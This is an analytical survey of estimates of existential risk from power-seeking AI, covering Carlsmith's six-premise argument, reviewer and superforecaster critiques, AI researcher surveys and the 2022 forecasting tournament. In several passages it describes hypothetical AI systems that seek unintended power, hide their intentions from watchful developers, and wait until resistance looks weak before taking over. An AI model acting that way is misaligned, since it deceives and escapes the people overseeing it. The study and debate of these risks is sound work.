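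On incentives, Carlsmith thinks planning and an understanding of power would help with many jobs people want done, and might appear in sophisticated systems even if nobody asked for them. His main reason for doubt is that collections of specialised programs might do those jobs just as well.

Carlsmith's 40% for the alignment premise depends on how strict the standard is. He expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek unintended power in any situation, because developers select systems for their measured behaviour and don't directly control or understand the systems' objectives. But the premise only concerns the situations a system meets after release, which its owners can partly control. A system that would seize a power grid given the chance meets this standard if it never gets one. Carlsmith thinks that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a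 lot.

The dangerous systems must also look attractive to deploy. A system could hide its intentions, but only if it cared about its own release, stood to gain from it and fooled people who were watching for deception. Carlsmith isn't sure how common such deception would be. Companies might also knowingly release a risky system because it was very profitable and a rival was about to release its own.

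A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and a sixteenth of one estimate of Covid-19's cost to the United States. Carlsmith expects smaller failures first, which would give companies and governments strong reasons to act. He still puts the chance of trillion-dollar failures at 65%, because the earlier premises assume that dangerous systems are tempting to release. He expects the least careful developers to release them and others to follow.

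Such damage falls far short of everyone losing power. People might recall products, pass laws or ban whole classes of system, much as nuclear accidents led countries such as the US to use less nuclear power. But if nobody has solved the technical problem, the failures could continue, and a system might behave well for years and act only when resistance looked weak. Carlsmith therefore gives this premise a probability of 40%.

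The final 95% is more a moral judgement than a forecast. Anyone who expects AI systems to build a good future after displacing people would put it lower. Carlsmith is concerned about a transfer of power that nobody chose, and does not claim that humans have a right to permanent power over AI. He admits that he hasn't thought much about this premise.

Carlsmith warned readers not to rely heavily on these numbers. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the list. He also felt that the scenario was "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future are generally wrong. Most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried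 about it, and he suspected that this had affected his judgement.

### The revision

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the total to more than 10%. He explained the change in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He had noticed that his numbers implied about 92% confidence that humanity would be fine once such systems existed. But when he imagined facing a machine that was better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be "more than 8% scared". He had also predicted that language models would improve quickly, yet the newest ones startled him when he used them. He concluded that his intuitions had not reflected what he already knew.

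Carlsmith thought that if he could foresee the fear, he should allow for it now, because a person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 5% who sees a 60% chance of ending up at 10% has an average of at least 6%, so 5% is too low. For the same reason, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability will double.

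This is a fairly weak reason for doubling an estimate, because it assumes that the later fear will be justified. Carlsmith gives a counterexample himself. People with a phobia of flying know they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. He trusts his future judgment about AI more, because by then he will have seen the machines.

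Carlsmith published no new numbers for the premises, but small increases would double his overall estimate. If he raised the first five probabilities to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46% and left the last unchanged, the product would be 10%.

### The reviewers and the superforecasters

Open Philanthropy invited outside reviews, and the twelve reviewers who made theirs public gave overall estimates from 0.00002% (one in five million) to more than 77%. Half of them gave 2% or less.

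Two reviewers reached a total of 2% for nearly opposite reasons. The philosopher David Wallace put 10% on feasibility by 2070 and 95% on trillion-dollar failures. An anonymous software engineer on an AI research team put 90% on feasibility and 10% on the failures. Faster progress in AI should therefore raise Wallace's total a lot but barely change the engineer's.

A second round of reviews came from 21 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions. The forecasting company Good Judgment organised it, and Open Philanthropy funded it. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes how the forecasters first answered alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform and gave final answers in May 2023.

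| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, 2023 | Invited reviewers, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 10% to over 99% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 20% to 90% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 0.1% to 80% |
| Trillion-dollar failures | 65% | 25% | 10% to 95% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | under 1% to 95% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 50% to 98% |
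| Overall | 5% | 1% | 0.00002% to over 77% |

The last column omits one reviewer's answer on the final premise, which the reviewer may have misread. It also omits the answers on individual premises from Nate Soares, who used a shorter version of the argument, though the 77% is his total.

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the premises about feasibility, incentives and alignment. Multiplying their medians gives about a 10% chance of trillion-dollar damage from power-seeking AI by 2070, not far below Carlsmith's 13.5%. The main disagreement is over whether such a disaster would end in existential catastrophe, which has a 38% chance on Carlsmith's numbers and only 2% on the superforecasters'.

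These reviews hardly changed Carlsmith's mind. The written arguments had not persuaded him, he was unsure how much a good record on short-range forecasts says about forecasts for 2070, and he thought the last premise was largely a question of ethics. He conceded that the low estimates should carry some weight, since high ones would have made him more confident. The superforecasters gave a higher probability for a longer period: a 6% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070.

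The invited reviewers disagreed most about alignment and about whether humanity would lose power. Leopold Aschenbrenner put the chance of humanity losing power at 20%. He thought people could correct the systems fairly easily if many systems were competing and defenders had AI help of their own. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long pessimistic about AI, was at the other extreme. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he put 85% on feasibility, 95% on alignment being much harder, and 95% on catastrophe if both hold. Most of his remaining hope was that humanity would have more time than he expected.

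Soares and Carlsmith disagree about how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. Soares expects a system to gain a decisive advantage once it can think well enough to design, say, microscopic machines that kill everyone at once. A design that is 90% finished does not have 90% of the effect, so there might be little warning. Carlsmith replied that one could say the same of aircraft, since a machine either flies or it doesn't, yet the first planes flew only a few hundred feet and improved gradually. If dangerous AI improves in the same way, people can learn from its failures while they are still able to correct them.

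### Whether six steps make the answer too low

Soares thought even 77% was probably too low, partly because of what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. They argue that people who split a claim into many steps tend to underestimate its probability, because they are reluctant to give any step a very high probability and don't fully assume that the earlier steps have come true when they judge the later ones. A forecaster who never goes above 90% for a single step cannot give a six-step argument more than 53% (0.9<sup>6</sup>), however certain they are of the conclusion.

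The same habit raises the estimated risk if the steps describe survival. If humanity must get six things right and a cautious forecaster gives each a 90% chance, the chance of survival is 53% and the risk is 47%. Soares thinks this is the better way to frame the problem because he regards catastrophe as the default outcome.

Carlsmith had anticipated the criticism. He restated his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also rewrote both versions in terms of things going well and got the same answer. He admitted that this was a weak test, because he had grown used to thinking in six steps. He argued more convincingly that a short argument can leave steps unstated that still have to come true.

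The reviews contain some evidence of the bias. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%, five times as high. Another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave probabilities that multiply to 44% and an overall figure of 65%. The fallacy doesn't fully explain either gap, because the median forecaster on one premise may not be the median forecaster on the next, and an overall figure can include catastrophes that happen even though one of the premises is false. Even a fivefold bias is small compared with the gap between 0.00002% and 77%, most of which must come from real disagreement about AI.

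### Uncertainty about each step

In *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates, a health economist who posted as Froolow, argued that the usual calculation makes the risk look too high. Bates surveyed 42 readers of three online communities interested in the subject, using questions based on Carlsmith's premises but assuming that AGI arrives. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. Bates then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the picks and repeated this 5,000 times. Each result was the risk in one world that might be ours, and slightly more than half of the results were below 3%.

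A simpler example shows why this happens. Suppose each of six steps has a true probability that is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. The average for each step is 0.5, so the mean product is 0.5<sup>6</sup>, or 1.6%. The median product, with three high values and three low ones, is 0.9³ × 0.1³, or only 0.07%. A single low value cuts the product to a ninth, and no high value can offset that. Of the 64 possible combinations, 57 give a risk below 1%. The combination of six high values gives 53% and accounts for more than half of the mean.

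Which figure to use depends on the decision. Someone who must bet once on whether a catastrophe will happen should use the mean, because one of the rare dangerous combinations might be the real one. The mean in Bates's simulations was 9.6%, while the headline figure of 1.6% was a geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low results much more influence than the ordinary mean does. The median is still useful because it shows that people may well learn the risk is lower than the mean suggests. Bates compared this to owning a house wired by one of two electricians, one of them terrible, where the owner should find out which one did the work before deciding whether to sell.

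The simulation also treats the steps as independent. If the six steps in the example were always all high or all low, the mean would be about 27% instead of 1.6%. Real answers probably fall in between, since a person who thinks alignment is easy may also expect governments to respond well. When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3%.

Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, objected that a few very low answers drive results like these. In any large survey, some people will forget to assume the earlier steps or will misjudge one of them. The random mixing then spreads their low answers across many of the simulated worlds. Jenner added that the same method, applied to a model listing many separate routes to disaster, would produce a very high risk estimate that would be just as misleading.

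A later test largely supports Jenner. At another commenter's request, Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, and the headline figure rose from 1.6% to about 7%. The original figure therefore depended heavily on the community's most extreme members. The lopsided pattern remained after the trimming, as the arithmetic of the example suggests it would.

### Thorstad's objection

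The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest total among the reviewers, 0.00002%, with the alignment premise at 0.1% and humanity's loss of power at 0.5%. He objects that Carlsmith gives too little argument for the idea behind the alignment premise, that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek power. In 2023 he pointed out that almost any agent, whether a toddler, a toad or a superhuman machine, could satisfy more of its goals if it had more power, but it doesn't follow that the agent will try to take power from humanity.

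*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) examines the leading defences of instrumental convergence and concludes that none establishes a version strong enough for the argument. Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, makes a similar case against mathematical arguments that AI agents will seek power. Carlsmith deliberately avoided relying on such models, so the earlier paper weakens his case less, but it leaves him with only informal reasoning for a premise that needs support.

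Carlsmith's list also makes the gap between misalignment and power-seeking hard to see, because his alignment premise is already about power-seeking systems. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) separates out the claim that misaligned systems will seek power, so a sceptic can give it its own probability.

The best reply is that Carlsmith's argument requires only some of the deployed systems to seek power, and he considers only systems that make plans and understand what power would do for them. A toad has no such understanding. In the exchange with Soares, Carlsmith says he included strategic awareness in the definition for this reason. Humans are a harder case for him. Another reviewer, Ben Levinstein, observed that most people understand power well but never try to conquer anything.

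That leaves good reason to lower the 40%, but a weak argument for a claim is not evidence that the claim is false. Someone who cut the 40% to 4% and kept Carlsmith's other numbers would get a total of 0.5%. Using Thorstad's 0.1% in place of the 40% would lower the total to about one in 8,000. To go that low, they would need strong grounds for thinking that dangerous power-seeking will be rare or easy to prevent, and doubts about the arguments to the contrary do not provide those grounds.

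Carlsmith also tested the 0.00002% estimate with the rule he had applied to his own. Anyone who holds that estimate must be at least 99.99% sure that they will never see evidence that would raise it to 0.2%, and few people could be that sure about a technology that changes so quickly. Thorstad has since called his own number "too generous". He also doubts that anyone can yet estimate AI risk sensibly.

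## What AI researchers say when asked

The main evidence about AI researchers' views comes from questionnaires. Unlike Carlsmith's reviewers, most AI researchers have never worked through a long argument about the risk before estimating it. Since 2012, several thousand of them have estimated the chance that advanced AI will end very badly for humanity. In the largest series of surveys, the median has usually been 5%, and the means have ranged from 9% to about 20%, depending on the year and the wording.

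### The surveys from 2012 to 2023

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early survey in 2012 and 2013, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, with some help from Ord on the questions. They wrote to 549 people in four groups and received 170 replies. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. Respondents gave an average of 18% to the worst outcome, "extremely bad", which meant an existential catastrophe. The average was 24% among people who had attended conferences on AGI and 8% among researchers from a list of the hundred most cited authors in AI, though only 29 of the hundred replied.

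AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, adopted the five-outcome question for a 2016 survey of authors at two leading machine-learning conferences. Ord used this survey. It set a higher bar for the technology, which it called high-level machine intelligence and defined as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives the survey's median probabilities as 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for a good one, 10% for a bad one and 5% for an extremely bad one, such as human extinction.

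In 2022 the group repeated the survey with 738 respondents and added questions specifically about extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, for which the group wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading venues the year before and received 2,778 responses. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) later published the 2022 and 2023 surveys together in a journal.

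Nearly all respondents to the 2023 survey answered the five-outcome question and one of three questions about extinction, assigned at random. In the broad version, respondents gave the probability that "future AI advances" would lead to human extinction or to an equally permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The control version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The century version added "within the next 100 years" to the end of the broad version.

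| Question | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 answers | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five outcomes: "extremely bad" | 5% | 14% | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment: broad | 5% | 15.7% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or disempowerment: control | 10% | 20.5% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extinction or disempowerment: century | not asked | not asked | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

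In 2023, 38% of respondents gave the worst outcome on the five-outcome question a probability of at least 10%. On the extinction questions, the share giving at least 10% ranged from 41% to 51% and was highest for the version about human inability to control AI.

### How the wording changes the answer

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe from loss of control can't be more likely than one from AI in general. Yet the version of the question about control drew higher answers than the broad version in both years. Each respondent was randomly assigned one version, and in 2023 the gap between the means was about 2.7 times its standard error, so random variation is an unlikely explanation. Naming a mechanism may make a disaster easier to imagine. Sandberg and Bostrom warned about that kind of bias in 2008.

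The five-outcome format seems to have lowered the mean. Its respondents could assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, and "extremely bad" is at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment, so their answers should have been at least about as high as those to the broad question. Instead, their mean was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the broad question, though both medians were 5%. The format may have restrained the most worried respondents, because the five probabilities had to add up to 100% and a high probability for catastrophe left less for the other outcomes.

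The hundred-year limit made surprisingly little difference. The median stayed at 5%, and the mean fell by less than two percentage points. The researchers may have considered the limit and judged that it mattered little, because their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, and much of the danger might come soon after. Or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

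The gap between the median and the mean reflects how divided the respondents were. On the broad question, the lower half of the answers were 5% or less, so they contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean of 16.2%. The upper half must therefore have averaged at least 27%.

Wording has an even larger effect on forecasts of when AI will arrive, which estimates like Ord's also depend on. Grace and colleagues asked one group when machines would be able to do every task and another when they would be able to do every occupation. Although the questions sound nearly the same, the year with a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Ord's estimate of a 50% chance by about 2120 is much closer to the answer about occupations. The format of the question also affected the forecasts. Researchers who chose a year for a given probability put the 50% point for tasks 17 years away, while those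 who chose a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

A study linked to the forecasting tournament covered in the next section found a more extreme result. College graduates gave estimates of AI extinction risk nearly a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". If AI researchers react the same way, their 5% might stand for a tiny number they don't know how to express.

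In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics, Katja Grace, who has led all the surveys, doubts that respondents overstate small risks. She argues that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1. She adds that people who think about AI risk for long will come across other small risks to compare it with, so their estimates should fall if the effect is real. But respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers. The point about whole numbers is convincing. The second argument is weaker, because people who already find AI frightening are more likely to spend a long time thinking about it.

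### Who answered, and how much they knew

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes a common criticism, that the survey's results may be skewed towards alarm. About 85% of the researchers invited in 2023 did not take part. If none of them would have given a probability of 10% or more on the extinction questions, the share of all invited researchers who would do so would be only 6% to 8%. Hardly anyone believes that, but a 15% response rate can't rule it out, so defending the results requires other evidence.

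AI Impacts has a fair amount of evidence on whether its survey mainly drew researchers who were already worried. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress", did not mention risk, and offered $50 for taking part. About 95% of those who began answering reached the end. Around 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but extinction did not come up until the third page. Even if the dropouts and the people who skipped the extinction question were always the least worried, the median would still be 5%. The response rate is ordinary for a survey of this size, and O'Donovan and colleagues got 4% when they recruited AI researchers in a similar way for a larger survey.

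The organisers also compared response rates and answers between groups. Women were about two-thirds as likely to respond as invitees overall, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who did their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, and their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was higher. Correcting for this second group's lower response rate would make the results slightly more worrying.

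Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. This is the best evidence against self-selection, because these respondents are very unlikely to have joined the survey out of long-standing concern about AI risk. Only about 10% of all respondents called the social effects of such machines a particular interest.

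That supports the median, but enthusiasts could still have raised the mean. Suppose a tenth of those who answered the broad question were very worried about AI and gave an average probability of 50%. Without them, the mean would fall from 16.2% to about 12.4%.

The same evidence also supports a different criticism, that the 5% is partly a quick reaction to an unfamiliar question, since people who can't remember thinking about the subject give that figure too. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Ord's argument about instrumental goals. The experts least familiar with such concepts were also the least concerned. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew the arguments, or perhaps they had never read them because the worry struck them as silly.

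Knowing how to build AI may not make someone good at forecasting it either. In the 2022 survey, the respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved to 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out in between, so some change was reasonable, but a forecast that moves thirteen years after little more than a year of news was never very firm. This is much weaker evidence about their judgement of danger, since a person can be wrong about when AI will arrive and still be right about the difficulty of controlling it.

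Grace concedes that expert predictions are inconsistent and unreliable. AI Impacts also admits that nobody knows which disasters the respondents had in mind. One question covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment, and some written comments suggest that many researchers worry more about outcomes in which people survive. Headlines about the 2023 results reported that researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, leaving out disempowerment. Journalists had made the same mistake with Ord's 1 in 10.

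Some social scientists object to the whole approach, arguing that asking for a single probability treats researchers as forecasters and gives them no room to describe the risks in their own terms. Grace replies that governments act on guesses about AI whether or not anyone writes them down. The surveys also corrected the false belief that nobody who works on AI takes the danger seriously. The evidence on that narrower point is strong, because even if the true share giving a probability of 10% or more were half the reported share, it would still be about one researcher in five.

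### What researchers make of the argument

The 2023 survey also covered some of the premises that Ord and Carlsmith use. Respondents judged how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Of the respondents, 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median below an even chance. Thorstad considers this step badly supported, and the typical respondent seems to have had doubts about it too.

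The researchers were more receptive to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a machine gives people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Of those asked, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today.

Soares's idea of a sudden jump in capability got some support. The median respondent saw a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within thirty years. More recently, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers about AI systems that improve AI. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those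 at the leading companies. Company staff may know more because they have used systems that outsiders haven't seen, but people who expect explosive growth also have more reason to join such companies.

In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, up from 48% in 2016, but they were split on the speed of AI progress. When Grace and colleagues asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose slower, 27% the current speed and 38% faster.

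Later surveys point towards more caution. Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey in which about 40% of AI researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% favoured it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. Opinion may well have shifted, but these questions differ from the one asked in 2023. A researcher could be most optimistic about somewhat faster progress in AI generally and still want to stop work on the few most powerful models.

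The best way to measure a shift is to ask the same questions again. AI Impacts did so in 2024 and said in an October 2025 reply that the results were "coming soon". It does not appear to have published them by early December 2026, so the 2023 figures are still the latest in the series.

### Groups selected for concern

People who work on existential risk give much higher answers. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in that field asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

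The summit's question did not mention AI and covered every cause, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so its median of 25% is better compared with Ord's total of 1 in 6 than with the AI researchers' 5%. The summit's figure is only about one and a half times Ord's, for a somewhat shorter period. The outcomes still don't match exactly, since Ord also counts an unrecoverable collapse, and the attendees interpreted "disempowerment" in different ways. One refused to count a future in which AI systems ran everything but human values still shaped it. Another put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely.

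Unaligned AI may account for less of the 25% than one would expect. When the organisers asked where people working on existential risk should direct more effort, 73% of attendees chose the danger of people seizing power with the help of AI. On average, attendees leaned slightly towards spending less on takeover by misaligned AI. The question concerned additional time or money, so attendees could have answered this way because misalignment already gets a lot of attention. One critic said that the organisers had largely invited people who shared an outlook, and that prominent memos circulated for the event had emphasised the danger of human takeover.

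*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people at an event at Harvard University, who answered a question adapted from the broad version. Before the event began, their mean answer was 50.5%, three times the AI researchers' mean, and their median answer was in the 40–60% band. The Harvard question offered ranges instead of a blank box and included the word "unimpeded", and it was asked more than two years later, after AI had advanced. Those differences might explain some of the gap. But the audience had also chosen to attend an event about whether AI might destroy humanity, and that kind of selection can easily produce high estimates.

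### Estimates from named researchers

Individual estimates are often called "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom", a term with no agreed outcome or date. Field's 2025 survey contrasts two computer scientists at the extremes. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who helped to develop modern neural networks, considers it effectively zero. The survey gives no time span for either figure. A later section covers LeCun's reasons alongside other arguments against loss of control.

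Such numbers became front-page news in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic after three years training models there and at OpenAI, and wrote in a post that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced the post and collected warnings from other experts. Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explained p(doom) to readers of the news site Axios, and TIME ran a cover story on the alarm, Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point* (2026).

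Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave the most specific estimate, a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans in the next ten years (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). Ord's figure is similar, at 10%, but Hubinger's claim is far stronger because it is about everyone dying, and within ten years rather than a hundred.

Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". The summary in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* gives no end date, so his estimate could be as alarming as Hubinger's or several times less so. For example, a 10% risk spread evenly over a century would be only about 1% for the next decade.

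*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the method of training AI on human feedback, as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The outcome is clear, and people could survive it, but the wording leaves the probability and the date vague. Ord gave numbers to avoid this vagueness.

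These researchers' estimates deserve some extra weight because they work close to the most advanced systems, and it is usually awkward to warn about one's own industry. But news editors choose which estimates to print, and a researcher who puts the risk at 1% rarely makes headlines. A figure of 10% was also less unusual than the coverage implied. In 2023 more than two-fifths of AI researchers had already put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or higher, mostly with no time limit. The ten-year deadline was the new part of Hubinger's estimate, and no question in the published surveys shows how many of his colleagues would agree with it.

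## The 2022 forecasting tournament and the dispute it left

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Unlike researchers answering a questionnaire, its 169 participants spent up to four months defending their estimates to people who disagreed. The economist Ezra Karger planned the tournament with Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered the study of superforecasters. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that they had noticed how often people cited the table of one philosopher's estimates in *The Precipice* and wanted to know whether experts would give similar ones.

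By the end of the tournament, the AI experts' median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters'. The institute has since looked for evidence about who is right. It brought some of the strongest opponents together in 2023 and checked the short-term forecasts in 2025.

### Who took part

Published accounts disagree about the sizes of the two groups. A summary of the AI results by Hadshar, written with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions. The two totals are almost certainly swapped, so the correct figures would be 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI. The others worked on nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general.

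The institute wrote to universities, companies and think tanks, asked its contacts to pass the invitation on, and chose the experts from about 500 applicants. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated AI as a major danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That may well have raised the experts' estimates. The superforecasters who took part may also have been more worried than superforecasters usually are, since three others told Karger they were staying away because they thought the experts were wrong.

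Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

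### Paying for forecasts about 2100

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit existential risk badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Organisers can easily reward a good forecast of next year's gold price, but not one about 2100. The institute set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 on the short-range questions. For the long-range questions it used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what others will forecast.

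Suppose Anna and Ben each predict the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100. Anna says 2%, Ben says 10%, and the median is 1%. Under a simple rule that squares the error in percentage points, Anna's penalty is 1 and Ben's is 81, so Anna wins the larger prize as soon as the answers are in. If Anna expects the superforecasters to weigh the evidence carefully, the best way to predict their median is to do the same, so paying her to guess other people's answers can encourage accuracy about the world.

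The method fails if someone knows better than the group, and it does not penalize mistakes that the whole group shares. Ben may have excellent reasons for believing 10%, but if he expects the superforecasters to say 1%, he earns most by predicting 1%.

Karger described a test in which 1,500 members of the public answered questions whose outcomes would soon be known. A third had no incentive, a third earned money for accuracy, and a third earned money for matching a group of superforecasters, a method called reciprocal scoring. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unpaid one. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder. But superforecasters have a proven record on short-range questions, and nobody knows whether they are equally good at forecasting 2100.

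Participants in the tournament also stated their own beliefs about the long-range risks, separately and without payment for accuracy. The headline results are based on these beliefs, although summaries often describe them as incentivised.

People who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to see less danger. The fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores gave a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100. The best fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%, lower than the median for superforecasters as a whole. These results would favour the lower estimates if reciprocal scores measured long-range accuracy, but nobody has established that they do. The best fifth of AI experts was also only five people. Hadshar adds that superforecasters did better overall only because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may know. People who assume that others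 think as they do will also score well if their own estimates happen to be near the group's.

### What the two groups forecast

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a global catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Natural events cause extinction | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
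| Global catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The expert figures for AI and nuclear war come from specialists in those subjects. The tournament defined both extinction and global catastrophe by the number of people who die, so a takeover that killed few or none would count as neither. Its forecasts therefore largely leave out Ord's scenario of a gradual shift to a future controlled by AI, and its 0.38% can't be compared directly with his 10%.

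The two groups agreed about asteroids and other natural dangers, so the experts weren't just giving higher numbers for everything. Karger suggests that people agree more easily when they have historical records to work from.

The two groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, and less about whether such a catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone. Dividing each group's median for AI extinction by its median for AI catastrophe puts the chance of that second step at 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument had a different main objection, which was that even a trillion-dollar disaster probably wouldn't end with humanity losing power.

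Superforecasters put the chance of nuclear war causing a global catastrophe at 4%, nearly twice their figure for AI, but they thought AI about five times more likely to cause extinction. Ord also ranked AI above nuclear war, but by a factor of a hundred.

Despite the low estimates, both groups gave AI the largest share when the institute asked them how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the risks. Someone can think a danger is unlikely and still think too few people are working on it. Superforecasters put nuclear war first only when they had to divide $50 billion in a world that was not yet spending anything on the risks.

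### Why so few people changed their minds

The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3% over the tournament, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger was reluctant to draw conclusions from this change, because participants may have been reacting to the news and many dropped out before the end. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the dropout rates as 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

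Some of the arguments were unproductive. Karger remembers an expert who relied on Ord's book, and a superforecaster who replied that these were "one random philosopher's beliefs" and therefore no evidence. In other exchanges, people revised a forecast after someone pointed out a fact they had missed. Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format for much of the trouble. One said that replies often took more than a week, by which time people had forgotten the original reasoning, and that most teammates were known only by anonymous usernames. Another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

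In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the organisers offer a less flattering explanation. The stalemate is easier to explain if participants were looking for evidence that supported what they already believed, and did so more freely where nobody would soon prove them wrong, than if they were updating by Bayes' rule. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people would be.

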